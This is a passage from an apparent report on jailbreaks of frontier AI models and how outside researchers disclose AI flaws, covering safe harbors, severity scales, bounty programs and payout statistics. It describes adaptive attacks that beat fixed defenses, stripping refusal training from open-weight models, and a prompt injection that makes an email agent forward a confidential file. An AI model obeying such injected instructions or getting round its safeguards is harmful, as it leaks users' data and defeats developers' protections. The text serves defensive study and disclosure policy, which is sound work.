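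*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) gives evidence that a fix can stop an attack in its original form and still fail against someone who keeps changing it. The study tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack, covering 7,826 harmful requests, and had three judge models vote on every apparent success. Attacks that disguised a request in a fixed way almost never worked. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that kept adapting to the model's replies.

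Even the original attack may occasionally get through. If a classifier blocks a technique 99% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success. In practice, 100 suspicious requests might get the account banned first. Anthropic also says the few answers that get past its new classifier aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

A developer can catch more variants of an attack by blocking more broadly. Anthropic's classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, so a jailbreak that only slightly succeeds should yield only harmless material. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Broader blocking also hinders people who defend computer systems. Anthropic intends the classifiers to block penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system with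 its owner's permission, because the model can't verify that permission. It doesn't intend to block debugging or secure coding, but the margin blocks some of that work too.

Developers can also loosen a filter after release. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) announced a change that cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. The change makes the product more useful to nurses and students, for example, but safety tests from before August covered a stricter filter than the current one.

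None of these repairs reaches an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded. Users can cheaply strip its refusal training and switch off any filters, and the developer can't recall the copies. Ordinary software also has unpatched copies, but most of their owners would benefit from the patch, whereas someone who wants harmful help from an AI model would rather keep the unprotected version. UK AISI sees early evidence that leaving harmful material out of the training data can keep a model from learning dangerous skills, though how well this works in practice is unclear.

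### Do fixed flaws come back?

Retraining can undo an earlier fix. OpenAI tested for this before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the company checked that its safeguards still covered all the jailbreaks from previous rounds of testing, and it also ran new attacks.

On OpenAI's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cut the failure rate to about a fifth of what it was. This is good evidence that a new version can resist known attacks better than the last, and OpenAI credits new training techniques. But these are overall rates. Astra may have complied with a few requests that GPT-5.6 Sol refused, and OpenAI gives no count of such cases.

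A fix may last longer in a separate filter than in the model. Anthropic deployed Claude Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, so at least some protection can pass from one version to the next. If a fix exists only in a model's training, the next round of training may undo it, and the developer would have to repeat it. Filters can go out of date too. UK AISI warns that a more capable model may be able to hold a conversation that a weaker monitor can't understand, so upgrading the model could make an unchanged filter less effective.

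How often fixed flaws return is still unknown. To find out, a developer could replay every fixed jailbreak several times on each new version and publish the share that worked again. OpenAI already keeps its old jailbreaks for testing, and 0DIN says it tests every model against every attack that has ever worked, so either could probably produce the figure.

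## How do outsiders report AI flaws?

An outsider who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually tells the vendor privately, gives it an agreed time to write a patch (often 90 days), and then publishes the details. In *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) argued that AI had no such process, only ad hoc reports of harm, and that AI flaws differ enough from software vulnerabilities to need a separate one.

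Suppose a freelance researcher gets the company's email agent to forward a confidential file. Her report has to go through the same steps as a report of a flaw in ordinary software, but most of those steps are harder.

### Permission to test

Outside researchers may break an AI company's rules before they have anything to report. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. They knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work. US laws on computer misuse and copyright also gave companies possible grounds to sue.

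The number of people this deters is unknown. The evidence came from informal discussions among researchers who went ahead anyway, so it excludes anyone who was deterred, as the paper acknowledges.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposed that companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules, and it would not be the sole judge of their good faith. Under a technical safe harbor, it would try not to suspend researchers' accounts, and would reinstate any it suspended by mistake.

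Because an attacker could claim to be a researcher, protection depends on what people did, such as whether they reported promptly and avoided harming users. This works for lawsuits, where a court can review the evidence afterward. It works less well for suspensions, because a developer has to decide what to do about a suspicious account while it is still in use. The paper therefore suggests letting universities or nonprofits vet researchers in advance, or giving suspended researchers a transparent appeal.

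OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its legal protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorized, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and support researchers if third parties bring claims. In its announcement, HackerOne did not name any AI developer that had adopted the safe harbor or mention account suspensions.

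HackerOne's safe harbor covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. The company with the email agent could authorize tests of its own software, but perhaps not of a model it rents from a developer. A company also can't promise immunity from prosecution. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not charge people for good-faith security research, but HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

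### Reproducing a random failure

The person who receives the report must check that the problem is real. With ordinary software, one run is often enough, but a language model's answers vary. If the researcher's attack works on 10% of attempts, someone who tries it five times has a 59% chance of seeing nothing wrong. They would need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success.

Her report should therefore give the number of attempts as well as successes. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2024, organizers required participants to submit statistically valid reports, and an independent panel settled disputes.

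The developer also needs to know exactly what the researcher tested. Developers told the FLARE-AI team (Longpre and colleagues) that they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and whether the user reached the model through a website, another product or a direct connection. Most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box. A software researcher can often keep an old copy of a program, but a hosted model may change before anyone checks the report. If the attack then fails, nobody knows whether the developer has fixed the flaw or the new version hides it.

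### Which reports do vendors accept?

Many AI vendors give outsiders nowhere to report flaws. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the reporting policies of 264 AI vendors drawn from product lists by the market research company Gartner. They searched the vendors' websites, bounty platforms and search engines, and found no reporting channel for 96 vendors (36%). About 40% ran a bounty program, 16% had a disclosure program without payment, and the rest offered little more than an email address.

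Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Piao and colleagues split the relevant text into 422 passages and classified each one. Two of the researchers independently classified a sample of 100 passages and largely agreed. The table shows how often these policies accepted or excluded some common types of problem.

| Type of problem | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
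| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations (made-up statements) | 1 | 6 |

This table omits most vendors because their policies don't mention these problems. The 27% for jailbreaks means three of eleven mentions, not 27% of all vendors. A vendor may still act on reports of problems its policy doesn't mention. For example, the vendor of the coding tool Cursor fixed a prompt injection flaw although its policy did not mention AI.

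Vendors gave several reasons for exclusion. Eight wanted evidence of a real effect on security, and seven regarded the reported behavior as normal for the product. Five said the problem could not be reproduced reliably. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all jailbreaks may be impossible. OpenAI said that model safety problems are not separate bugs that it can fix directly.

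Google's first argument is reasonable when a user tricks a chatbot into writing a rude poem, but not when the answer helps the user attack somebody else. Because a complete fix is difficult, a developer has good reason not to promise one by a certain date, but it can still use the report to train a filter. Eight vendors, including OpenAI and GitHub, excluded AI problems from their formal programs but accepted unpaid reports through another form or address.

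Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers may also lose the legal protection of a safe harbor for security research if the security program excludes jailbreaks. They object, too, that developers assess findings privately and have an incentive to play down their severity. Both have direct experience of the process, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers before release.

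Piao and colleagues found a large gap between the problems vendors accept reports about and those the public complains about. Toxic or discriminatory content and misinformation made up 41% of 320 publicly reported incidents involving vendors in the sample, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The incident database relies heavily on news coverage, so it probably overrepresents embarrassing chatbot answers relative to unpublicized break-ins. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track bad answers, though they don't argue that vendors should treat every one as a security problem.

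These policies date from August 2025 or earlier, and vendors have been revising them quickly. Anthropic has since opened a HackerOne program for reporting possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5.

### How severe is it?

A developer that accepts a report has to decide how urgently to respond. In *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Mitchell (2026) reported on a draft scale that Anthropic had published for this purpose, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The company scores each one on four axes:

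- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The sum of the scores gives a level from 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can then raise the level, for example if the jailbreak has already revealed a dangerous vulnerability in widely used software or if no repair is likely soon, but they can never lower it. A score of zero for capability gain ends the calculation at level 0.

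Anthropic illustrates that rule with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. If a model found the same vulnerability today, its severity level would be 0, because every scanner already detects it and the finding would no longer help an attacker.

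A grade needs a date because it can go up as well as down. A jailbreak scores zero for discoverability while a trusted reporter keeps it secret, then gets the full score once it is public. The zero makes sense if nobody else knows the technique, but it makes the grade too low if attackers have found it independently.

The ban on lowering the level is also limited, because it applies only after somebody has scored the four axes. A developer that wanted a low grade could give a low score for capability gain. Anthropic's dispute over the Amazon report on Fable 5 was largely about this axis, and the scale would have clarified the disagreement but could not have settled it.

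Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* criticizes the scale for leaving out what a model is connected to. The same jailbreak matters much more in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. Software security's standard severity score has had the same problem for years. It doesn't account for whether attackers are using a vulnerability or what the vulnerability would expose in a particular organization. The article also argues that a neutral body should own any shared scale. It favors the security nonprofit OWASP, which is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. The article's author helped found that project.

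A government could do the grading instead. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that US agencies receive reports, reproduce the attacks, try them on other companies' models and judge their severity. This would remove the developer's conflict of interest and show which other models share the flaw. But researchers would then need the agencies' permission to publish. Neither this proposal nor Anthropic's scale would help much with the email agent's leaked file, since both concern jailbreaks rather than prompt injection.

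### Repair and notice to other developers

A software vendor can usually point to the lines of code it changed, and the person who reported the vulnerability can check the new version. According to CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response*, it isn't always clear what "fixing" a vulnerability would mean for AI. (CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University, coordinates reports that affect several vendors.)

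One practical answer is to report the success rate of the researcher's attack before and after the repair, using the same number of attempts. If the attack worked 10 times in 100 before and never in 100 afterward, the repair has clearly helped. But the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the calculation used earlier for safeguard trials. The company should also try reworded attacks.

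First, somebody has to work out whose flaw it is. The email agent may have leaked the file because of the company's settings or because of the underlying model. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on another developer's model either forward reports to that developer or tell researchers which model they use and where to report its flaws.

If the flaw is in the model, other developers' models may share it. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two jailbreaks, found by different researchers, that each worked on many companies' systems with almost the same wording. CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on March 6, 2025, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8. It published the note on April 25, so the first five had 50 days' notice and X had 17.

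Only DeepSeek, of the seven vendors, had a statement on record. It called the finding a traditional jailbreak rather than a vulnerability in the system's design. According to the note's summary, various vendors had changed their services, but the entries for individual vendors don't show which ones. The note lists Microsoft's Copilot as affected but records no notice to Microsoft. The process warned several competitors about a shared problem, but an outsider can't tell from the record who fixed it.

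A researcher who doesn't use a coordinator may have to fill in a different form for each company. Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI to replace these forms with a single report. They compared 12 existing reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Researchers wanted short forms, while the people who received reports wanted more detail.

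The resulting form has eight steps but only six required fields. People filing a report first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Their answers determine which questions follow. If such material is involved, the form directs them to the proper authorities instead, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.

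FLARE-AI then produces a machine-readable report, which the researcher can download or send to several developers, government agencies and incident databases at once. If she names a particular model, the system adds the relevant recipients. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a similar system, where a developer such as Meta would subscribe to every report tagged with the name of its model. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copies of reports, so there is no central store of unfixed flaws for attackers to steal.

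Security researchers tested prototypes of the reporting system by filing reports on real flaws they had found earlier. Their complaints led to changes such as adding "unknown" as an answer option. Nobody has yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes. The system would have saved somebody from contacting seven companies separately in 2025, though it could not have forced the companies to reply.

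### What should stay secret?

Once a developer has fixed a flaw in a hosted model, publishing it is less risky than publishing a flaw in software that users are slow to patch. But the same attack may still work on other companies' models and on open-weight copies, so its exact wording should stay private at least until other affected developers have had time to respond, and perhaps longer.

Keeping everything private also has drawbacks, because a developer that knows a report will never become public has less reason to fix the flaw quickly. Longpre and colleagues cite research that found outside disclosure has made companies release patches for ordinary software much faster. In its disclosure policy, as quoted by CyberScoop, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks them to coordinate the timing. It also tells them not to reveal even the existence of a vulnerability without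 notice from the company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that nondisclosure agreements prevent some findings from ever becoming public.

Secrecy often covers the number of valid reports a developer receives as well as the wording of the attacks. An attacker can reuse the wording, but can do little with a count, such as six valid reports in March. Suppose two developers each confirm 40 flaws in a year. The first confirms 25, 10, 4 and 1 in successive quarters, and the second confirms 10 in every quarter. If both publish only the annual total, outsiders can't see that discoveries have slowed only at the first. If both publish nothing, outsiders can't even compare the totals.

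A program could publish enough for a discovery curve without giving away any attacks:

| Field | What outsiders could learn |
|---|---|
| Month of the report and month of the repair | How fast testers find flaws and the developer fixes them |
| Product version and broad type of flaw | Whether the curve changes after an update |
| A number shared by all reports of the same flaw | How often testers find the same flaw independently |
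| Whether the flaw also affects earlier versions | Whether it is new or testers had missed it |
| Severity level and date of grading | Whether serious flaws are becoming rarer |
| Total testing hours or attempts each month | Whether fewer finds simply reflect less searching |

Even these fields could help an attacker if they revealed that a version had a serious unfixed flaw. The program could publish monthly totals immediately and hold back the details of each flaw until the developer fixes it or six months pass, whichever comes first. Without that time limit, the detailed record would leave out flaws the developer never managed to fix.

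## What do bounties for AI flaws pay?

The freelance researcher who got the company's email agent to forward a confidential file might earn several thousand dollars for her report, or nothing, depending partly on the kind of program that receives it. Conventional security bounties pay for software vulnerabilities, such as a login page that lets a stranger into someone's account, while bounties for model behavior pay for things the AI itself does wrong, such as obeying a hostile email or explaining how to make a biological weapon. The largest advertised rewards are for security. Programs that pay for model behavior usually either exclude jailbreaks or admit only approved applicants.

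The table lists the main programs and the date of the terms shown. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

| Program | Terms from | What it covers | Who may enter | Top reward | Secrecy | Continuous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Nov. 2026 | Software vulnerabilities | Anyone | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Until OpenAI allows release (2023 rule) | Yes |
| Anthropic, security | May 2026 | Software vulnerabilities | Anyone | — | — | Yes |
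| Meta | July 2025 | Security and privacy, including extraction of training data | — | — | — | — |
| Microsoft | March 2026 | Security program extended to AI | — | — | — | — |
| OpenAI, safety | March 2026 | Hijacked or harmful agents; no jailbreaks | Anyone | $7,500 | Same basic rules as security | Yes |
| OpenAI, biology | July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks | Approved applicants | $50,000 | Nondisclosure agreement | Yes |
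| Anthropic, jailbreaks | June 2026 | Universal jailbreaks in biology | Approved applicants | $35,000 | Nondisclosure agreement | No end date announced |
| Google, AI | June 2026 | Harmful agent actions, data leaks, model theft; no jailbreaks | Anyone | $20,000 | — | Yes |
| xAI | July 2025 | No bounty for model flaws | — | — | — | — |

### How OpenAI's rules changed

OpenAI launched its first bug bounty on April 11, 2023, with rewards from $200 to $20,000 (OpenAI, 2023). It excluded jailbreaks and other model safety problems. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* reports that the company asked people to submit these through a separate form, because investigating them takes a lot of specialist research. According to BestHub's *OpenAI Launches $20K Bug Bounty*, researchers had to keep the details of a vulnerability secret until OpenAI authorized their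 release, typically within 90 days.

OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) announced changes to the company's bug bounty program, and Abdullahi's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* reported that the top security reward rose from $20,000 to $100,000. Later that year OpenAI also offered money for jailbreaks, but only in biology and chemistry, for a limited time, and to people it had approved. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer all ten test questions, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answers using several jailbreaks. OpenAI could give smaller awards to others at its discretion.

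OpenAI (2026) opened its public Safety Bug Bounty on March 25. It covers agents that attackers can hijack, harmful actions by OpenAI's own agents, leaks of proprietary information and ways around account restrictions. Jailbreaks remain out of scope. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives the top reward as $7,500, for a severe and consistently reproducible problem reported with clear recommendations for fixing it.

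A prompt injection attack has to work at least 50% of the time to qualify. The freelance researcher's attack worked on 10% of attempts, so it would miss the threshold, even though sending the same email to 1,000 similar agents would hijack about 100 of them. The threshold is also hard to apply to borderline cases. If OpenAI's staff tried each attack ten times, an attack that works 60% of the time would still miss the threshold in about one of every six such checks.

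She might still have a case. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2026, quotes more detailed rules under which OpenAI accepts less reliable attacks if the result is serious and the researcher can show the success wasn't a fluke. The critique calls the 50% threshold far too high because one success can cause substantial damage.

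OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into a continuous program on July 9 and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. The previous round covered only GPT-5.5 in one product for about three months. The new program covers GPT-5.6 and later frontier models, so researchers can keep searching for jailbreaks after each update. They still have to apply and sign a nondisclosure agreement.

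In November 2026, OpenAI again raised its maximum security reward, this time to $172,000, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). The base reward for an exceptional critical finding stayed at $100,000, so the increase came entirely from bonuses for high-quality reports and for researchers who keep submitting them. Rewards for less exceptional findings changed more. The midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical vulnerabilities more than quadrupled on average, and a critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. OpenAI also plans short campaigns that pay extra for testing newly launched features, where new flaws are most likely to appear.

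### Anthropic, Google and the rest

Anthropic has paid for jailbreaks longer than OpenAI has. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 in August 2024 for a new universal jailbreak, and Anthropic (2025) raised the limit to $25,000 the following May. By June 2026 the limit was $35,000, according to the Effective Altruism Forum critique.

Both earlier rounds tested safeguards that Anthropic had not yet deployed, so they were closer to extra testing before release than to continued testing afterward. The May 2025 round ended on May 18, after less than three weeks, but participants then moved to a new program covering Claude Opus 4 and any later safety systems. Anthropic limited entry so that it could respond to submissions quickly. It also invited reports of universal jailbreaks circulating publicly, but did not promise to pay for them.

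Anthropic's security bounty is separate and public. Anthropic won't pay for a report that lacks enough detail to reproduce the problem. In May, Anthropic (2026) closed its unpaid disclosure program to new submissions and directed people to the bounty instead, so the kinds of security reports that previously went unpaid may now earn a reward.

Google's rewards depend on the importance of the product and the kind of harm. Google pays more for a report of a hijacked agent in Search than for the same problem in NotebookLM, its note-taking tool. It doesn't pay for jailbreaks that only produce forbidden content, or for hallucinations.

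There is less evidence on other developers, and it is older. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, compared seven developers' bounties for model flaws. It found none at xAI or at the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu, and found that Meta paid only for privacy and security problems. Quinn reports in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* that Microsoft has since extended its program to cover AI.

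### Advertised rewards and actual payments

OpenAI runs its bounty programs on Bugcrowd, a platform that publishes the number of rewarded reports and the recent average payouts. These averages are far below the advertised maximums.

| OpenAI program and date | Advertised maximum | Average paid | Average as share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security, first day, April 2023 | $20,000 | $1,287.50 | 6.4% |
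| Security, three months to late March 2026 | $100,000 | $590.95 | 0.6% |
| Safety, first days after public launch, March 2026 | $7,500 | $500 | 6.7% |
| Safety, three months to June 2026 | $7,500 | $250 | 3.3% |

Most vulnerabilities are minor, and a company sets its maximum payment for exceptionally serious ones, so a low average doesn't prove that OpenAI underpays. Payments can also vary widely around the average. Pringle (2023), in *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’*, reported 14 rewarded findings on the first day, most worth $200 to $300, so a few much larger payments must have raised the average to nearly $1,300.

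Still, a researcher deciding where to spend a month should probably ignore the maximum award. OpenAI had rewarded 209 security reports by March 2025, according to Abdullahi, and 409 a year later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. If the 200 reports rewarded in that year earned the recent average of $590.95, OpenAI paid about $118,000 for all of them, little more than one maximum award.

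Even impressive findings can earn modest sums. In September 2026, The Hacker News reported that three researchers at the security company Hacktron had taken over several OpenAI employees' accounts and reached an internal code repository. They stopped there and reported the problem, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. OpenAI said the award was only for the part of the finding that involved its own systems, because its bounty didn't cover the outside company's forum software involved in the other part. The payment came too early for the November increase, which OpenAI backdated by only 30 days.

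In its public jailbreak challenge in February 2025, Anthropic paid more than the prizes it had announced, which developers rarely do. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the prizes were $20,000 for the first participant to pass all eight levels with a universal jailbreak and $10,000 for the first to do so with several jailbreaks. Anthropic paid $55,000 in total, but that was only about $15 per hour participants spent, and all but a handful of them earned nothing.

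### Why only six rewards?

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty had rewarded six reports by the time the Effective Altruism Forum critique appeared. The average reward over the previous three months was $250, the program's minimum. A few days after the public launch, Quinn had counted two rewards averaging $500. If the other four were each $250, the program had paid about $2,000 in total, or 4% of the prize for one biology jailbreak.

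It is unclear how long the program took to pay those six rewards. The critique dates the program to July 2025, but OpenAI announced it in March 2026, so it may have run privately in between. The program paid about two rewards a month if it began in March 2026, or about one every two months if it began in July 2025.

The critique offers three possible explanations: OpenAI's systems may already be robust, too few people may be looking, or OpenAI may interpret its rules narrowly to save money. Its author thinks robust systems are the likeliest explanation. However, the number of rewards can't distinguish between them, as some invented figures show:

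| Explanation | Hours of searching | Flaws found per 1,000 hours | Share that qualify | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust systems | 10,000 | 0.6 | 100% | 6 |
| Low participation | 600 | 10 | 100% | 6 |
| Narrow rules | 10,000 | 10 | 6% | 6 |

In the last case, searchers found 100 flaws and OpenAI rejected 94. Outsiders would see six rewards, as in the other two cases.

OpenAI's own testing provides some evidence that its models are robust, since the newer ones resist known prompt injections much better than the older ones. An average payout equal to the minimum reward could also mean that only minor flaws remain, or that OpenAI grades reports harshly.

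At about the same time, the security company Zenity Labs found a critical vulnerability in OpenAI's agents, The Hacker News reports. It could have let an attacker set up an AI agent inside a customer's organization, with an employee's access. OpenAI had fixed it by June 8, 2026. The cause was a conventional web flaw, so it is weak evidence of how well the models resist manipulation. But it points to another possible reason for the low count, that some of the worst agent problems belong in the security program. OpenAI says its staff may move reports from one program to the other, and nobody outside the company knows how many they have moved.

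Participation may well have been low, since the program was new to the public and paid little. The security bounty, which paid up to $20,000, had rewarded 14 reports on its first day in 2023, but it covered a much wider range of ordinary bugs.

OpenAI's published rules are narrow: they exclude most jailbreaks, require a high success rate for prompt injection, and require evidence of material harm. These limits alone could explain a low number of paid reports, even if OpenAI isn't trying to avoid paying. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing how many people took part, how many reports they submitted, and how many it rejected for each reason. Many irreproducible reports would suggest robust systems or careless reporters, while many genuine but excluded problems would suggest that narrow rules explain the low number.

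### What HackerOne's totals can show

HackerOne publishes figures for many programs, which avoids relying on six reports. But it sells bounty programs, AI testing and help with backlogs, so it benefits when customers believe all three are urgent. HackerOne (2026) reports that organizations paid researchers $89.1 million through its platform between July 2025 and June 2026. Its data for that year include 92,194 valid reports, an average of about $970 each. The average for paid reports would be higher if the 92,194 include reports to unpaid disclosure programs.

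Only a small part of that money seems to go to AI findings. A figure of $2.1 million for AI has been attributed to HackerOne's 2025 report, but it is unconfirmed and doesn't appear in the company's own summary of the report, Williams's *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security*. Williams counts 1,121 programs that cover AI. If the $2.1 million figure is right, those programs paid an average of less than $1,900 each for AI findings in the year.

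Williams reports that valid AI findings rose by 210% in a year, while the number of programs that covered AI or had a valid AI report rose by 270%. Findings grew to 3.1 times their earlier number and programs to 3.7 times, so findings per program fell by about 16%. The rise in findings therefore doesn't by itself show that AI systems became much less secure.

That fall is no better as evidence of improving security, because many of the programs were new and may have covered AI for only part of the year. The 270% increase implies about 303 programs the year before and 818 new ones. Suppose the original 303 covered AI throughout both years and the new ones covered it for half a year on average. The second year would then have had the equivalent of 712 full-year programs, 2.35 times as many as the first, and reports per full-year program would have risen by 32%. Without the programs' start dates,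 it is unclear whether reports per full-year program rose or fell.

Growth rates for particular kinds of flaw are harder still to interpret. HackerOne's 2026 report puts the two-year increase at 557% for leaks of a system's hidden instructions and 455% for misinformation. An increase of 557% could come from a small number of reports, such as a rise from 7 to 46. The misinformation increase could partly reflect rule changes, since many vendors used to reject reports of made-up statements, and a program that starts accepting them will record more.

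Automated searching can also increase the number of flaws reported, even when no system has become less secure. Williams reports that "hackbots" made more than 1,100 submissions, nearly half of them valid. These programs mostly found a common type of website vulnerability, but similar tools could have the same effect on reports of AI flaws.

Together, the two annual reports would suggest that AI findings are slowing sharply, but only if both measured the same thing over matching periods. In that case, the 222% two-year growth given in the 2026 report would mean that an initial 100 findings became 310 after one year and 322 after two. Annual growth would have dropped from 210% to about 4%.

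But HackerOne doesn't explain what it counts as an AI report in 2026, or whether it has reclassified earlier ones. The two reports may also start their years in different months. A change in counting rules or dates could produce the apparent slowdown, so the figures don't establish a real one. A better comparison would follow the same programs under the same rules in both years and adjust for the hours people spent searching.

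HackerOne's backlog figures, which cover all kinds of vulnerability, are hard to reconcile. The number of valid reports still open rose by 131% between 2024 and 2026, although the average time to resolve one fell from 135 days to 62. When reports arrive and leave at the same steady rate, the number open equals the number arriving per day times the average number of days each stays open. If reports had kept arriving at the same rate, the faster fixes should have cut the backlog by more than half. For the backlog to reach 2.3 times its earlier size, reports would have had to arrive about five times as fast.

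A more likely explanation is that the average covers only resolved reports. An organization that fixes its easy vulnerabilities in a week and leaves the hard ones open for years will report a short average time to fix and a growing backlog. Checking reports also takes time. The security leaders HackerOne surveyed said they needed an average of 30 hours to validate a critical finding. At $100 an hour, that would cost $3,000, about three times the platform's average payout for a valid report.

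## Do larger rewards bring better findings?

Google barely changed the rewards in its main bug bounty from 2013 until July 2024, when it raised the top reward from $31,337 to $101,010. Over the next six months, outside researchers found far more vulnerabilities in Google's most sensitive products. It is much less clear that they found more vulnerabilities overall, or that the same would happen with flaws in AI systems.

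### Google's reward increase

Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, analyzed 957 vulnerabilities that 487 researchers reported to Google in 2023 and 2024. The team worked at Google and could use its internal records. They counted each problem once, however many people reported it, and left out findings from special events and grants. For comparison, they used 367 vulnerabilities from two Google programs whose reward tables hadn't changed, one for abuse of its services and one for its open-source software.

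Monthly findings rose from an average of 35.4 before the reward increase to 48.3 after it, a gain of about 13, or 37%. Findings in the comparison programs rose by 11%. The 95% interval for the gain of 13 runs from about 4 to 22, so random variation is an unlikely explanation. But the averages would also differ if findings had been climbing steadily all along. Wang and colleagues therefore fitted one straight line to the 18 months before the increase and another to the six months from July onward, and looked for a jump or a change in slope. They estimated a jump of 13 findings and a slope steeper by 3.7 a month, but both intervals included zero. Another test showed that two lines fit the data better than one, which suggests that something changed around July but doesn't identify the cause.

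In October 2024, Google's cloud business got its own bounty program, with similar rewards and its own publicity. Wang and colleagues had included cloud findings in their total. When they removed these findings, which made up about 40% of the total before the split, the overall rise disappeared, though findings in the most sensitive products still increased. The cloud announcement may have produced the overall rise, or a large grant that Google offered in December may have drawn leading researchers away from the rest of the program.

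### What the extra money bought

Economists measure a response like this by its elasticity, the percentage change in quantity divided by the percentage change in price. Google's average payment per vulnerability rose by 177%, from $1,507 to $4,175, while findings rose by 37%. The elasticity was therefore 37/177, or about 0.21. At that rate, doubling the average payment would bring roughly 20% more findings.

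| Findings | Change per month | Elasticity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, programs with higher rewards | +13 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| Most sensitive products | +3 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |
| High or critical severity | +6 | 0.26 | 0.08 to 0.65 |
| Reports of exceptional quality | +4 | 2.16 | 0.70 to 9.00 |
| All, comparison programs | +2 | 0.14 | -0.70 to 1.80 |

The interval for the most sensitive products is wide because the monthly rates imply only 6 vulnerabilities in the 18 months before Google raised the rewards and 20 in the six months after. Even so, the increase in the monthly rate is too large to be chance. Google also redrew its product categories when it raised the rewards, so relabeling could explain part of the increase unless Google sorted the older findings by the same standard.

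The evidence that larger rewards bring more severe findings is weaker. Reviewers rated more findings high or critical after the increase, but the share of findings with those ratings hardly changed, and the trend lines before and after the increase showed no reliable jump. The evidence for better findings therefore comes mostly from where researchers looked and how good their reports were.

Average payment is also an imperfect measure of price, since it rises when researchers find better vulnerabilities, even if the reward table stays the same. It rose by 76% in the comparison programs. The elasticity of 0.21 may therefore underestimate how strongly researchers respond to posted rewards.

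Judging by the averages, Google's monthly payments rose from about $53,000 to $202,000. The extra $148,000 works out to about $11,500 for each of the 13 additional vulnerabilities. That is nearly eight times the old average because Google also paid more for findings it would have received anyway. If only the three additional findings in the most sensitive products mattered, each cost about $49,000. That could still be good value for a company with billions of users, but a smaller company might do better to hire someone.

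### Veterans and newcomers

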